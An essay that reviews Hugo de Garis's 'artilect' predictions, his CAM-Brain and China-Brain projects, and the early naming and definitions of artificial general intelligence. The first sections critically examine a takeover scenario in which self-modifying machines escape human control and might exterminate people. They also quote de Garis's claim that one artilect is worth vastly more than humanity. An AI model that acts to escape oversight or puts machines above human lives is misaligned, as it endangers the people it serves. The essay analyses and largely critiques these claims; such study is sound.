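In de Garis's account, people could only watch as an artilect changed itself, because understanding what a change would do to its mind would take a greater intellect than theirs. A change might also remove whatever sympathy the machine had for them. De Garis pointed out that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without much thought, and suggested that an artilect short of materials might decide to exterminate humans as the inferior species that consumed the most. He didn't think rules like the science fiction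 writer Isaac Asimov's, which forbid robots to harm humans, would last in a machine that altered itself at random.

The weak point in the argument is the standard that decides which changes survive. A machine whose top goal is to cure malaria can check whether changing that goal would lead it to cure more malaria. It nearly always wouldn't, so the machine has a reason to keep the goal. Selection can also follow somebody else's standard, as it has for the thousands of years that people have bred dogs to be obedient. De Garis could reply that breeders understood dogs well enough, whereas an artilect would run its own experiments and nobody could follow them. That is a fair worry about a machine that changes itself at random and without supervision, but it doesn't show that every very capable machine must work that way.

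De Garis later gave a reason why even the first artilects would be hard to predict. The brain has about a quadrillion connections, too many for engineers to specify, so he expected them to evolve artificial brains by trial and selection without understanding the result. This prediction has held up fairly well. Engineers today don't choose the connections in large neural networks one by one, and they often can't explain why a network behaves as it does. However, they mostly train networks by calculated small adjustments rather than trial and selection, and they choose what the training rewards.

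De Garis doubted that governments would stop the development of artilects in time. In 1990 he thought a world state able to enforce a ban was unlikely to emerge within the 20 to 50 years he expected artilects to take. He also expected military powers to refuse to hold back, in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots".

The definition damages the argument here. A defence ministry wants soldier robots that follow orders, and a machine that follows orders is not an artilect in de Garis's 1990 sense. Military rivalry is a reason to build more intelligent machines, but it leads to uncontrollable ones only if intelligence brings loss of control, or if ministries in a hurry accept machines they have not checked. Either may well be true, but de Garis built it into the definition when he needed to argue for it.

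### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

In the 1990 paper, de Garis imagined humanity dividing over artilects much as it had divided over capitalism and communism. He used the name "Cosmists" for people who would let artilects evolve freely, because he expected the machines to leave the Earth for the cosmos. He called their opponents, whose concerns stay on this planet, "Terras" or "Terrestrialists". By the 2001 draft, he was calling them "Terrans".

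*The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper by de Garis with the same title as his book, lists the arguments of each camp. Cosmists think human life is brief and small in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and they see artilects as the next step in evolution. Scientists among them who reject traditional religion find awe and purpose in the project. De Garis added that human curiosity, a huge artificial-brain industry and the rivalry between China and the United States would make artilects almost impossible to stop, though a Terran could accept all this and still think it a mistake to build them.

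The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. Nobody can rule this out, so only a world without artilects is free of the risk. Terrans also object that Cosmists would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it.

De Garis took both sides on whether to build artilects. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, De Garis (2001) wrote that never creating artilects would be a greater tragedy than the end of the human species, and that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. He admitted that this sounds monstrous. He wanted the public to have a chance to stop researchers like him, but he didn't think the research should stop yet, because the machines would be too useful for the next 30 years or so.

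De Garis defended his Cosmist side with a story in the 2001 draft. A visitor with godlike powers comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into multicellular life, which means there will be no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. De Garis thought that if this is a tragedy, then so is halting evolution at the human level, even though the rise of larger creatures was bad for the bacteria.

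Unlike bacteria, people have plans for their grandchildren. The story also depends on whether artilects would be conscious, a question de Garis had set aside in 1990. Beethoven's music matters because somebody hears it. If Searle was right that a program alone never produces a mind, people might die to make room for machines that experience nothing, and it is hard to see what the Cosmists would have gained. De Garis argued in the draft that nature builds conscious brains out of molecules, so engineers who copied nature closely enough would build a conscious machine. Searle could have accepted that argument, but it covers only artilects that resemble brains in whatever way produces consciousness, and de Garis also expected engineers to move on from copying brains to their own designs.

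Cyborgs, the third camp, want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. Some hope this will prevent the conflict, since nobody would be left to object if everybody converted. De Garis called this naive because people would convert at different rates. His example in the draft is a mother who adds a grain of advanced computing matter to her baby's brain. The grain could do trillions of times as much as the brain, so almost none of the child's thinking would be human, and de Garis thought the mother had in effect killed her baby. He expected Terrans to hate such people as much as they hated artilects, and to fear them more because they would be hard to recognise.

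### How far above the brain?

De Garis often wrote that artilects could be trillions of trillions of times above the human level. In the 2008 paper, he derived such figures by comparing how many times per second machines and the brain can flip a bit (change a 0 to a 1 or back).

| Quantity | De Garis's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections each × 10 bits per second = 10^16 | The product is right |
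| Handheld device | 10^24 atoms × 10^15 flips per second = "roughly" 10^40 | The product is 10^39 |
| Handheld device compared with the brain | 10^24 times faster | 10^23 times, using 10^39 |
| Asteroid-sized device | 10^52 flips per second | At 10^15 flips per atom, this takes 10^37 atoms, or a rock about 600 metres across |
| Asteroid-sized device compared with the brain | 10^36 times faster | The division is right |

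The slip in the second row hardly matters, because an apple contains closer to 10^25 atoms, which would give 10^40 flips per second after all. His figures for asteroids are less consistent. In the essay of February 2001, asteroids are hundreds of kilometres across and contain 10^36 atoms, yet perform 10^55 flips per second, which would take 10^40 atoms, the number given in the draft of the same year. A rocky asteroid 100 kilometres across has about 4 × 10^43 atoms, so he underestimated his largest machines.

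Heat is a more serious problem than the atom counts. An AND gate, a standard component of computers, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it. The gate has therefore lost information, and the laws of physics require that loss to release a little heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit lost. A handheld device that lost 10^40 bits per second would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

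De Garis knew that such a device would explode, and he relied on reversible computing to prevent it. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, so it loses no information. The computer works out an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting state. In theory this can produce almost no heat, but reversible circuits stay cool by running slowly, and de Garis needed his to switch a quadrillion times per second. The figure of 10^40 is best read as a ceiling, since nobody knows how to build the device.

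He also needed engineers to store one bit on each atom, and he extrapolated from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to predict that they would do so by about 2020. Physicists have done something close to this in laboratories. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte in the positions of single chlorine atoms, and in 2017 a group at IBM stored one bit in a single holmium atom, both at very low temperatures. Commercial products used far more atoms per bit. A memory card that went on sale in 2019 held a terabyte, or about 8 trillion bits, and weighed around a quarter of a gram, which is roughly a billion atoms for each bit, counting the plastic.

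The danger de Garis described requires machines that are cleverer than people, not a trillion trillion times cleverer, so it could still arise even though his forecast was off by a factor of a billion. A remark in his 2008 paper weakens his case more. He wrote that the best supercomputers of the day were already close to the brain's 10^16 bits per second, yet were "far from being intelligent by human standards". A machine could therefore match the brain on his measure without having anything like its abilities. The measure captures neither breadth nor skill, because a supercomputer that only forecasts the weather flips as many bits as one that can hold a conversation.

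If equal rates don't bring equal intelligence, a rate 10^24 times higher need not bring intelligence 10^24 times greater, and it isn't clear what 10^24 times greater intelligence would mean. De Garis partly accepted this in the February 2001 essay, where he said that massive intelligence requires speed and size but that they don't guarantee it. He thought it also required an understanding of how the brain uses its circuits, which he expected molecule-sized robots to provide by exploring living brains. His arithmetic supports the modest conclusion that a shortage of hardware would probably not prevent artilects for ever.

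### The artilect war

De Garis predicted a war between two groups of people, in which artilects need not take part. Billions die in both the 2001 draft and the 2008 version. In the 2008 version, household robots improve every year until their intelligence makes their owners uneasy. Political parties form around the three camps, and opponents murder the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. Terrans realise that they will lose unless they act before artilects exist, so they seize the world government, which de Garis by then thought likely by mid-century, and begin to kill Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have anticipated this and armed themselves. In the 2001 draft, the Cosmists instead hide on an asteroid, build artilects there and hold off the Earth with a superior weapon.

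De Garis's prediction of war depends on timing, although he called its logic relentless. The draft's glossary defines "climbing time" as the years between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the point where their intelligence shoots up. If this took less than about five years, de Garis wrote, the quarrel would have no time to grow and there would be no artilect war. People might instead have to fight the artilects, with no chance of winning. He guessed that the climb would take at least ten years, and probably a lot longer, because the brain is so complex. By his own reasoning, someone who expects machines to improve very suddenly should therefore reject his prediction of war.

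In the draft, De Garis also considers eight ways humanity might escape the catastrophe. He rejects them all, some only narrowly. He calls it "definitely a plausible scenario" that people get used to artilects, which then ignore them and leave the planet, but he objects that responsible Terran leaders would never take the risk. He also thinks Cosmists might escape into deep space and build artilects that leave the solar system. These possibilities are hard to reconcile with his claim that a major war is "almost certain". None of the eight has people settling for useful, obedient machines, which the 1990 definition had excluded.

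De Garis's evidence that opinion would divide evenly came from votes at his own lectures. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did, and he concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

That result is surprising and suggests that a good many people find the Cosmist position attractive, but it can't support much more. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines and had just heard it from a man who wanted to build them. De Garis reported no dates, places or numbers of voters, and his question didn't specify the size of the risk. Raising a hand in a lecture hall also carries no risk, so the vote gives little indication of who would kill or die over the issue. He noted that most people, like him,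 were "highly ambivalent". A public of people who can see both sides seems less likely to go to war than one split between two groups of fanatics, even if both would produce the same vote.

De Garis based his figure of billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath", on a graph of major wars. It shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extended the curve to the late 21st century. Repeating the calculation with the average growth rate between 1815 and 1945 gives 4 to 17 billion deaths for a major war in 2090, depending on the figure used for the Second World War. The upper end is more than the number of people likely to be alive then. Historians usually put the Napoleonic Wars at several million dead, and starting from 5 million lowers the estimate to about 1.5 billion.

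The arithmetic works, but three wars are very few data points for a curve, and de Garis chose the ones that fit. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million people or more in the 1850s and 1860s, long before the curve reaches that number. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far more destructive. Even a reliable curve would only predict how deadly a great war would be if one broke out, not whether one would break out or whether it would be about artilects. De Garis also raised his estimate of total political deaths in the 20th century (from wars, purges and genocides) from 200 million in 2001 to 300 million in 2008.

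### Reception and later use

Some of de Garis's colleagues accused him of assuming that enough computing power would produce intelligence by itself. He answered in the 2001 draft that they might be right, but that it changed little because science would eventually learn how nature builds an intelligent creature. On this argument artilects remain possible, but de Garis can no longer claim to know when they will come.

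Ray Kurzweil published the February 2001 essay on his website and argued with de Garis in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*. De Garis described the encounter as optimist against pessimist. They agreed that machines would far surpass people, but Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines, the Cyborg position that de Garis had called naive. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, went further towards merging than either of them when he had electrodes implanted in his arm in 2002 to connect his nerves to a computer. The documentary *Building Gods* presented both his views and de Garis's.

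Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, read the book as a religious apocalypse in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). As in religious apocalypses, the world divides into two camps, a terrible war follows, and beings without human limits inherit the universe. De Garis would hardly have objected to the word "religious", since he himself described Cosmism as a religion for scientists and artilects as gods. Geraci's reading helps explain the story's shape and why it appealed to some people, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast is true.

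The word "artilect" spread a little beyond de Garis. In September 1999, someone posted *Artilects & stuff* to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, writing that readers could join a Cosmist or Terran team online and that de Garis apparently headed both. At about the time of Sony's robot dog Aibo, the language site World Wide Words recorded a weaker sense of the word, in which an artilect was any device that learned on its own and so could be a toy dog. In February 2001, de Garis bet that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years.

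The debate did eventually reach the public, but under other names. De Garis's *The Artilect War* (2008) was printed in a volume called *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*, and most later writers preferred "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" to "artilect". Neither term implies that people could or could not control the machine. Few besides de Garis and his interviewers kept using "artilect". Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, for example, introduced him in 2012 as best known for the artilect war, and called his third camp "Cyborgists".

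De Garis repeated the prediction after ChatGPT appeared. In an interview described in an August 2023 Hungarian news report, Index's *Az emberiség túlélése a tét*, he called such programs idiot savants, highly skilled in one area but without a broad understanding of the world. ChatGPT could by then draft contracts, write computer code and answer questions about medicine, so the description fits only if producing text counts as a single area. He expected AI to approach human intelligence in the following years and then pass it. He still thought stopping the research was unrealistic and still expected war, because most people would refuse to be the second species. In an undated interview, Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, he describes himself as a former professor of computer science who now works on broader questions about AI, cosmology and the future of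 civilisation.

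## De Garis's attempts to build an artificial brain, 1993–2010

While warning the public about artilects, de Garis was also trying to build artificial brains. In 1993 he started the CAM-Brain Project at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto (CAM stands for "cellular automata machine"). He wanted to evolve many small neural networks, each for one function, and join them into a brain. In *An artificial brain*, de Garis (1994) aimed for a million networks. He also hoped to have a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most neural networks at the time he set this goal had tens or hundreds.

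De Garis and Korkin (2001) recalled in *An artificial brain* that the idea began when de Garis evolved a network that made a pair of simulated stick legs walk. He then imagined a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy, with separate networks for behaviours such as walking straight, turning left and pecking at food. Other networks would detect signals from the surroundings and switch between behaviours. But each network he added slowed the simulation, and his Macintosh could handle only about a dozen.

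In 1992 a colleague told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays, chips that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. He realised that a program could breed such strings, and so evolve circuits at the speed of electronics.

### How a module evolved

De Garis called each small network a module. It grew inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, which formed a cellular automaton, a grid where every cell changes at each tick of a clock according to fixed rules and the states of its neighbours. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, described the process, which has four stages:

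1. **Growth.** A "chromosome" of 91,008 bits includes six bits of instructions for each cell, such as to grow straight, turn left or split. Some cells start as neurons and the rest are blank. The neurons send out growth signals, and a blank cell that receives one becomes part of a branch and passes the signal on as its six bits direct. Some branches carry signals to a neuron and others carry them away.
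2. **Running.** The module receives streams of 0s and 1s. Each 1 that reaches a neuron adds to its total or subtracts from it, and the neuron fires when the total passes a threshold.
3. **Scoring.** The computer compares the module's output with a target that a person has chosen. If the target is a smooth curve, the computer first replaces each 1 in the output with a short pulse and adds up the pulses where they overlap. With a pulse of 1, 4, 9, 5, −2, for example, two 1s in a row produce the curve 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. The smaller the total gap between this curve and the target, the better the score.
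4. **Breeding.** The best chromosomes exchange sections and undergo random changes, and their offspring form the next generation.

A run used 30 to 100 chromosomes and 200 to 600 generations, so evolving one module could require growing and testing 60,000 networks. On the CAM-8, a special-purpose computer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evolving a module took up to 69 minutes. At that rate, evolving 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days.

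Evolution determined the wiring inside each module, but people had to choose the module's function, inputs, target and connections to other modules. De Garis and his colleagues allowed half an hour of human thought per module. At that rate, four engineers could specify 32,000 modules in two years, assuming somebody already knew which 32,000 functions make up a brain.

### The CAM-Brain Machine and the kitten

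Michael Korkin's firm Genobyte, in Boulder, Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine to speed up the process. Its programmable chips formed a single cube of cells, which held one module at a time. To run a whole brain, the machine would load each module from memory in turn, run it briefly and store its output for the others. *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) gave a later specification with almost twice as many modules.

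| | Design of December 1998 | Specification of November 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable chips | 72 | 72 |
| Neurons per module, at most | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Modules, at most | 32,768 | 64,640 |
| Neurons in total, at most | 37.7 million | 74.5 million |
| Cell updates per second, at most | 152 billion | 131 billion |
| Ticks per second for a full brain (calculated from the figures above) | about 335 | about 147 |

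The designers expected the machine to evolve a module in about a second. That is realistic for a short run of 10,000 networks, but the longest runs needed 829 billion cell updates, which would have taken at least five seconds. Either time would have been much shorter than 69 minutes.

Controlling a robot was harder. De Garis and colleagues estimated that each module would have to run for 50 to 100 ticks, 10 to 20 times a second, or 500 to 2,000 ticks per second. A brain of 10,000 modules could have reached about 1,100 ticks per second. By that estimate, a full brain would have been too slow under either specification, although Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* reported that the team hoped 300 ticks per second would be enough.

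The robot was to be a life-sized kitten called Robokoneko, Japanese for "robot child cat", with 23 motors, a camera for an eye and microphones for ears. De Garis and his colleagues acknowledged that they chose a kitten to attract media attention and, through it, more funding. The kitten's behaviour would also let people judge the artificial brain, which they could not see working inside a computer.

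Bioprocess Online (1999) reported that some experts doubted whether ever-bigger neural networks would explain how a brain represents the world. The developers admitted that they couldn't predict exactly how their brain would perform once they had linked it to the kitten.

### What single modules could do

The first results came from software simulations, because Genobyte had not finished the machine. One module computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. It got 240 of 256 output bits right, and 15 of the 16 errors came from the delay while signals crossed the cube. Another module, a timer, correctly output thirty 0s, then twenty 1s, then twenty 0s. A third could tell a signal that repeated every six ticks from one that repeated every ten.

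Buller and colleagues evolved a memory unit that started firing after four pulses on one input and stopped after four pulses on the other. It scored perfectly on 32 test cases that were not used to evolve it. In their abstract, they called the technique "a key to strong Artificial Intelligence". By then, "strong AI" could refer either to a mind or to a level of ability. A one-bit memory is useful for building either, but it is a very small part of what would be needed.

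De Garis was proudest of a module named after David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had discovered cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines moving at particular angles. The module received signals from a grid of 12 × 12 points. When a horizontal line swept down the grid, the module produced 35 more 1s than when the same number of points lit up at random. It could therefore distinguish a moving line from noise, but the experiment included no stationary or vertical line, so the result doesn't show that the module detected motion or a particular angle.

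De Garis and Korkin also found that a module could follow an arbitrary curve for only a limited time. To control the kitten for longer, they planned to use a series of modules, each producing one slice of the movement. De Garis thought few people would care how any one module worked once there were millions of them.

The team began using the real machine in December 1999. De Garis, Buller and colleagues presented some of its first results in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (2001). They wrote that single modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them, so the project was still at its first stage in the year the billion-neuron brain was due.

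That year's *Guinness Book of World Records* nevertheless listed the machine as the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain", with 74.5 million neurons, according to *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a short magazine article. The figure is the machine's maximum capacity and does not mean that anyone had evolved that many neurons and connected them to do something.

### The end of the project in Brussels

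De Garis left ATR in February 2000 for Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the machines for about half a million dollars. In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Broderick (2002) sent a mailing list de Garis's own account of what happened next.

The machine arrived in the summer of 2000. Starlab's old building had poor air-conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut the power. It worked properly after the laboratory moved, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and de Garis's hardware colleague switched it off over the internet. De Garis hoped that a loan would settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001.

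This is de Garis's side of a bitter quarrel, and he had also lost a project he had worked on for years. Still, he had every reason to mention a working brain if there had been one. He remembered that the machine "really did evolve neural circuit modules in a few seconds", and that he had seen it running for only about a month. Genobyte had built four machines. By the summer of 2002 he thought that the three in Japan and Europe were probably sitting unused, while his former colleague had the fourth.

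### Utah and Xiamen

De Garis then moved to Utah State University, where he looked for money to build a second machine and began working on quantum computing. He claimed that a quantum algorithm could measure the fitness of all 2^N possible chromosomes of N bits at once, which would make evolution unnecessary.

A quantum computer can work on a superposition of all the chromosomes, but reading it out gives only one result. Grover's algorithm, the best general method for searching without further clues, needs about 2^(N/2) steps for a chromosome of N bits. For a CAM-Brain chromosome, that would be about 2^45,504 steps, which no computer could complete.

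In 2006 de Garis moved to China, first to Wuhan and later to Xiamen University. He presented a plan for the China-Brain Project at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. He planned to spend 3 million RMB (about $440,000) over four years evolving some 15,000 modules to control a robot. By October of that year, *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, gave a budget of 10.5 million RMB, a staff of about 20 and a target of 10,000 to 50,000 modules. The planned robot was now NAO, a two-legged model from a French company, instead of the kitten.

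The new modules could accept photographs of 60 × 60 pixels. The team photographed six people five times each, and evolved a detector for one person using three photographs of that person and three of each of two others. The detector recognised the other two photographs of that person. The team gave no figure for the detector's response to the three people whose photographs were not used to evolve it.

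They also evolved detectors for shoes and mobile phones. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time. That is respectable for one detector, but at the same error rate, a thousand detectors for objects other than faces would produce about 50 false alarms whenever the robot looked at a face.

The errors would also have interfered with the team's most interesting idea. If every detector gave a negative answer, the robot would treat the object as new and evolve a detector for it on the spot. This would have let the brain add to its own abilities, at least in recognising objects. But if a hundred detectors each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and their errors were independent, all of them would correctly give a negative answer only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the robot would hardly ever detect that an object was new.

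The project also relied increasingly on ordinary software. The team controlled the robot's movements with the program that came with it instead of evolving modules for them, and expected to buy speech recognition software. A group working on self-awareness had not yet settled its aims. De Garis and colleagues acknowledged that after six months there was "not a lot to report on in terms of completed work". They planned to connect about a dozen modules into a first "micro-brain" once they had written the software to do so.

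De Garis retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to finish. A later account of the laboratory still described the brain's thousands of detectors as future work.

### Would enough modules have added up?

The Xiamen team compared their plan to Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", in which many unintelligent agents together form an intelligent whole. Animal brains also contain specialised parts, such as the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found, but natural selection tested whole animals and so favoured parts that worked well together. De Garis, by contrast, evolved each module separately, for a purpose that a person had chosen, and left human "brain architects" to make the modules work together. He and his colleagues at ATR expected this last task to be their biggest challenge.

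Scoring the networks was another difficulty. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from about 2001 on Ben Goertzel's website, pointed out that the machine needed to know exactly what output a network should give for each input. No list of correct outputs exists for learning to deal with other people. De Garis said in the profile that "real AI" was "still many decades away", because nobody knew how the brain stores a memory or what an idea is. He saw his machines as early steps towards general intelligence and did not expect the kitten to have it.

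The kitten and the Chinese robot were both meant to convince a casual observer that a brain controlled their behaviour. Convincing an observer is a poor test of generality, because a robot could do it with several hundred movements that people had programmed one at a time. A better test would have been to give the robot a job for which nobody had evolved a module, and see whether its existing modules could do it together. That would have required an assembled brain, and nothing in these accounts suggests that de Garis ever had one.

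## The naming of artificial general intelligence and its first formal definitions, 1997–2010

The term artificial general intelligence was about a decade old when de Garis presented his plan for a Chinese artificial brain in 2008, at a conference with the term in its title. People had coined it at least twice. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in a 1997 paper about future weapons, and a group of AI researchers came up with it again in about 2002 while looking for a book title.

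### Gubrud's military definition

Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is mostly about machines that would assemble products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. He feared that these machines would start an arms race. If a country's stock of them doubled with each generation, a rival that began one generation late would have half as many weapons, and a rival that began three generations late would have an eighth as many. Each side would therefore feel pressure to start building first, and perhaps to attack first.

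Gubrud thought AI could create much the same danger even if molecular machines proved unworkable, provided it was AI of a certain kind. He called this kind "advanced artificial general intelligence" and gave it three features:

- It rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed.
- It can acquire general knowledge and reason with it.
- It is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

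Gubrud's examples of the work such systems could do were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems could imitate the brain but didn't have to. They also didn't need to be "conscious", so his definition left out Searle's question.

Gubrud wrote that during the Cold War, people limited how fast countries could develop and build weapons, because people get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight. Computers had already replaced them in many lines of work. But a weapons industry still depends on people if even a few of its steps need them, so a collection of specialised programs does not remove the limit. A general replacement for the human brain would remove it, and he expected the result to be a war machine that leaders could order into action without delay or resistance.

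De Garis had defined artilects as machines beyond human control. Gubrud also mentioned that machines might escape control, but the arms race he described could happen even if they always obeyed their governments.

### A title for a book

The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, did more than anyone to popularise it, and he had used it before he learned of the paper.

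In about 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was *Real AI*. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. In an interview, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said another reason for changing it was that he was also using machine learning to study genetic data, which he considered real AI too, though it was narrow by his own standards.

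Kurzweil's term "strong AI" was already available, but Goertzel objected to it. The opposite of strong is weak, and it seemed to him needlessly insulting to call other people's programs weak, especially when Deep Blue played such strong chess. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting strong AI with narrow AI, but "strong" and "narrow" are not opposites. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about minds, which Goertzel describes as the hypothesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. His description is closer to Russell and Norvig's version than to Searle's.

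The people on the email list considered "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI". In his written account, Goertzel credits "artificial general intelligence" to Shane Legg, who had worked at Goertzel's company Webmind in the late 1990s and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In the interview he was less certain, saying that the suggestion came from either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur, and that each might think he invented it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who had also worked for Goertzel, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the others worried that Americans would read GAI as "gay".

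Legg and Voss liked the link with psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a common factor, general intelligence or *g*, which IQ tests are meant to measure. The link is weaker than it seems, because the correlation comes from tests on humans, and a machine can have one human ability without the rest, as Deep Blue did.

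Goertzel had doubts about every word of "artificial general intelligence". He disliked "artificial" because it suggests a tool, and he hoped to build agents. He thought "general" was too strong, since any real system will be better at some problems than others, and that nobody is completely sure what "intelligence" means. He adopted the name because he liked the alternatives less. He later remarked that it was the sort of phrase that seems obvious in hindsight, which would explain why people invented it more than once.

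### A meeting place and an insult

The book appeared as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel dates it to 2005, but its publisher, Springer, lists the hardcover under November 2006. The editors wrote that the research they had collected had no name and that they were giving it one.

The field was small. Goertzel (2007) estimated that out of 2,000 people at an AI conference, at least 50 would now be interested in discussing human-level general intelligence, and he counted this as progress. Five years earlier, he said, the main AI conferences had held no workshops on such topics. In May 2006 he and Bruce Klein, the president of Goertzel's company Novamente, held a workshop on AGI. It brought together academic and industrial researchers, such as Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM, and futurists such as de Garis and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about how to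 make superhuman AI safe. Goertzel found the two groups surprisingly close, and he thought many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit to their colleagues.

A regular series of AGI conferences began in 2008. Gubrud and Goertzel, who lived near each other in Maryland, first met at the second conference, held in Arlington, Virginia, in 2009. Goertzel remembers the year as 2010.

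The name "artificial general intelligence" appealed to people who thought AI had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to the original goal, according to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, calls the name "a pejorative". She thinks it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work on human-like machines and everybody else, whose narrower aims looked frivolous by comparison.

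Springer's description of the book supports Bryson's account. It contrasts AGI with "run-of-the-mill" AI research and opens with Marvin Minsky's remark that the field had produced only "dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel had rejected the term "strong AI" partly to avoid insulting other researchers, but the name "general intelligence" still implied that their work was lesser.

Mitchell's account can be true as well, since a name that a minority rallies around will often annoy the majority. Fifty people out of 2,000 were too few to take anyone's funding, so the insult probably did little practical harm in those years. Bryson's more important point is that work on narrow goals, including games, later helped to advance machine intelligence as a whole. AlexNet, for example, only classified photographs, but because it succeeded, many researchers took up neural networks and later used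 them for much broader systems.

### Nilsson's employment test

Even with a shared name, researchers had no agreed way to recognise success. In a 2005 article for *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, an American computer scientist who had worked on AI since the 1960s, proposed a practical test. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people do for pay. He called this the employment test and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs machines could do acceptably.

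In his lecture slides, Nilsson put the employment test next to the Turing test. His example jobs included meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. These jobs require many abilities that a typed conversation can't test, such as carrying a load of tiles up a ladder. The employment test also doesn't require a machine to pretend to be human. An employer wouldn't object to a financial examiner that did long sums instantly, although this would reveal it as a machine in Turing's game.

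But the fraction of jobs that machines can do doesn't measure how general any one machine is. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, and engineers write 600 programs that do one job each. Machines can then do 60 per cent of the jobs, but every program is narrow, and the 601st job will need a new one. A single machine that had learned the same 600 jobs would give the same figure, and it might well learn the 601st in a week. Nilsson saw the difference and argued for building the second kind of machine, a general-purpose system that people could teach. To find out whether they had built one, researchers would also have to count the jobs that a single system could learn.

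The test also depends on the labour market. Work changes as machines take over parts of it, so a fixed list of jobs will slowly go out of date, and a new list may leave out whatever machines already do well. The test's scale stops once a machine can do every job, so it couldn't be used to compare two machines that had both reached that level.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg, meanwhile, had begun a doctorate with Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, and they looked for a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

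An *agent* is anything that chooses actions. An *environment* is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a numerical *reward*. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter took this idea from animal training. A trainer can't tell a dog what to do but can give it a treat when it does the right thing, and the dog works out the task from the treats. An environment can reward an agent for winning a game, solving a puzzle or almost anything else.

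In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and gets a reward when it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins land heads nine times out of ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, and an agent that learns from its observations will soon switch to guessing two.

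Legg and Hutter required that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. In the coin game, for example, a correct guess could earn 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The agent's expected total, written V, is then a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent does in that environment. With fair coins, always guessing one head gives a V of 0.5, and always guessing two heads gives 0.25.

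To capture the "wide range", Legg and Hutter included every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, even those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. They instead gave more weight to simple environments than to complex ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

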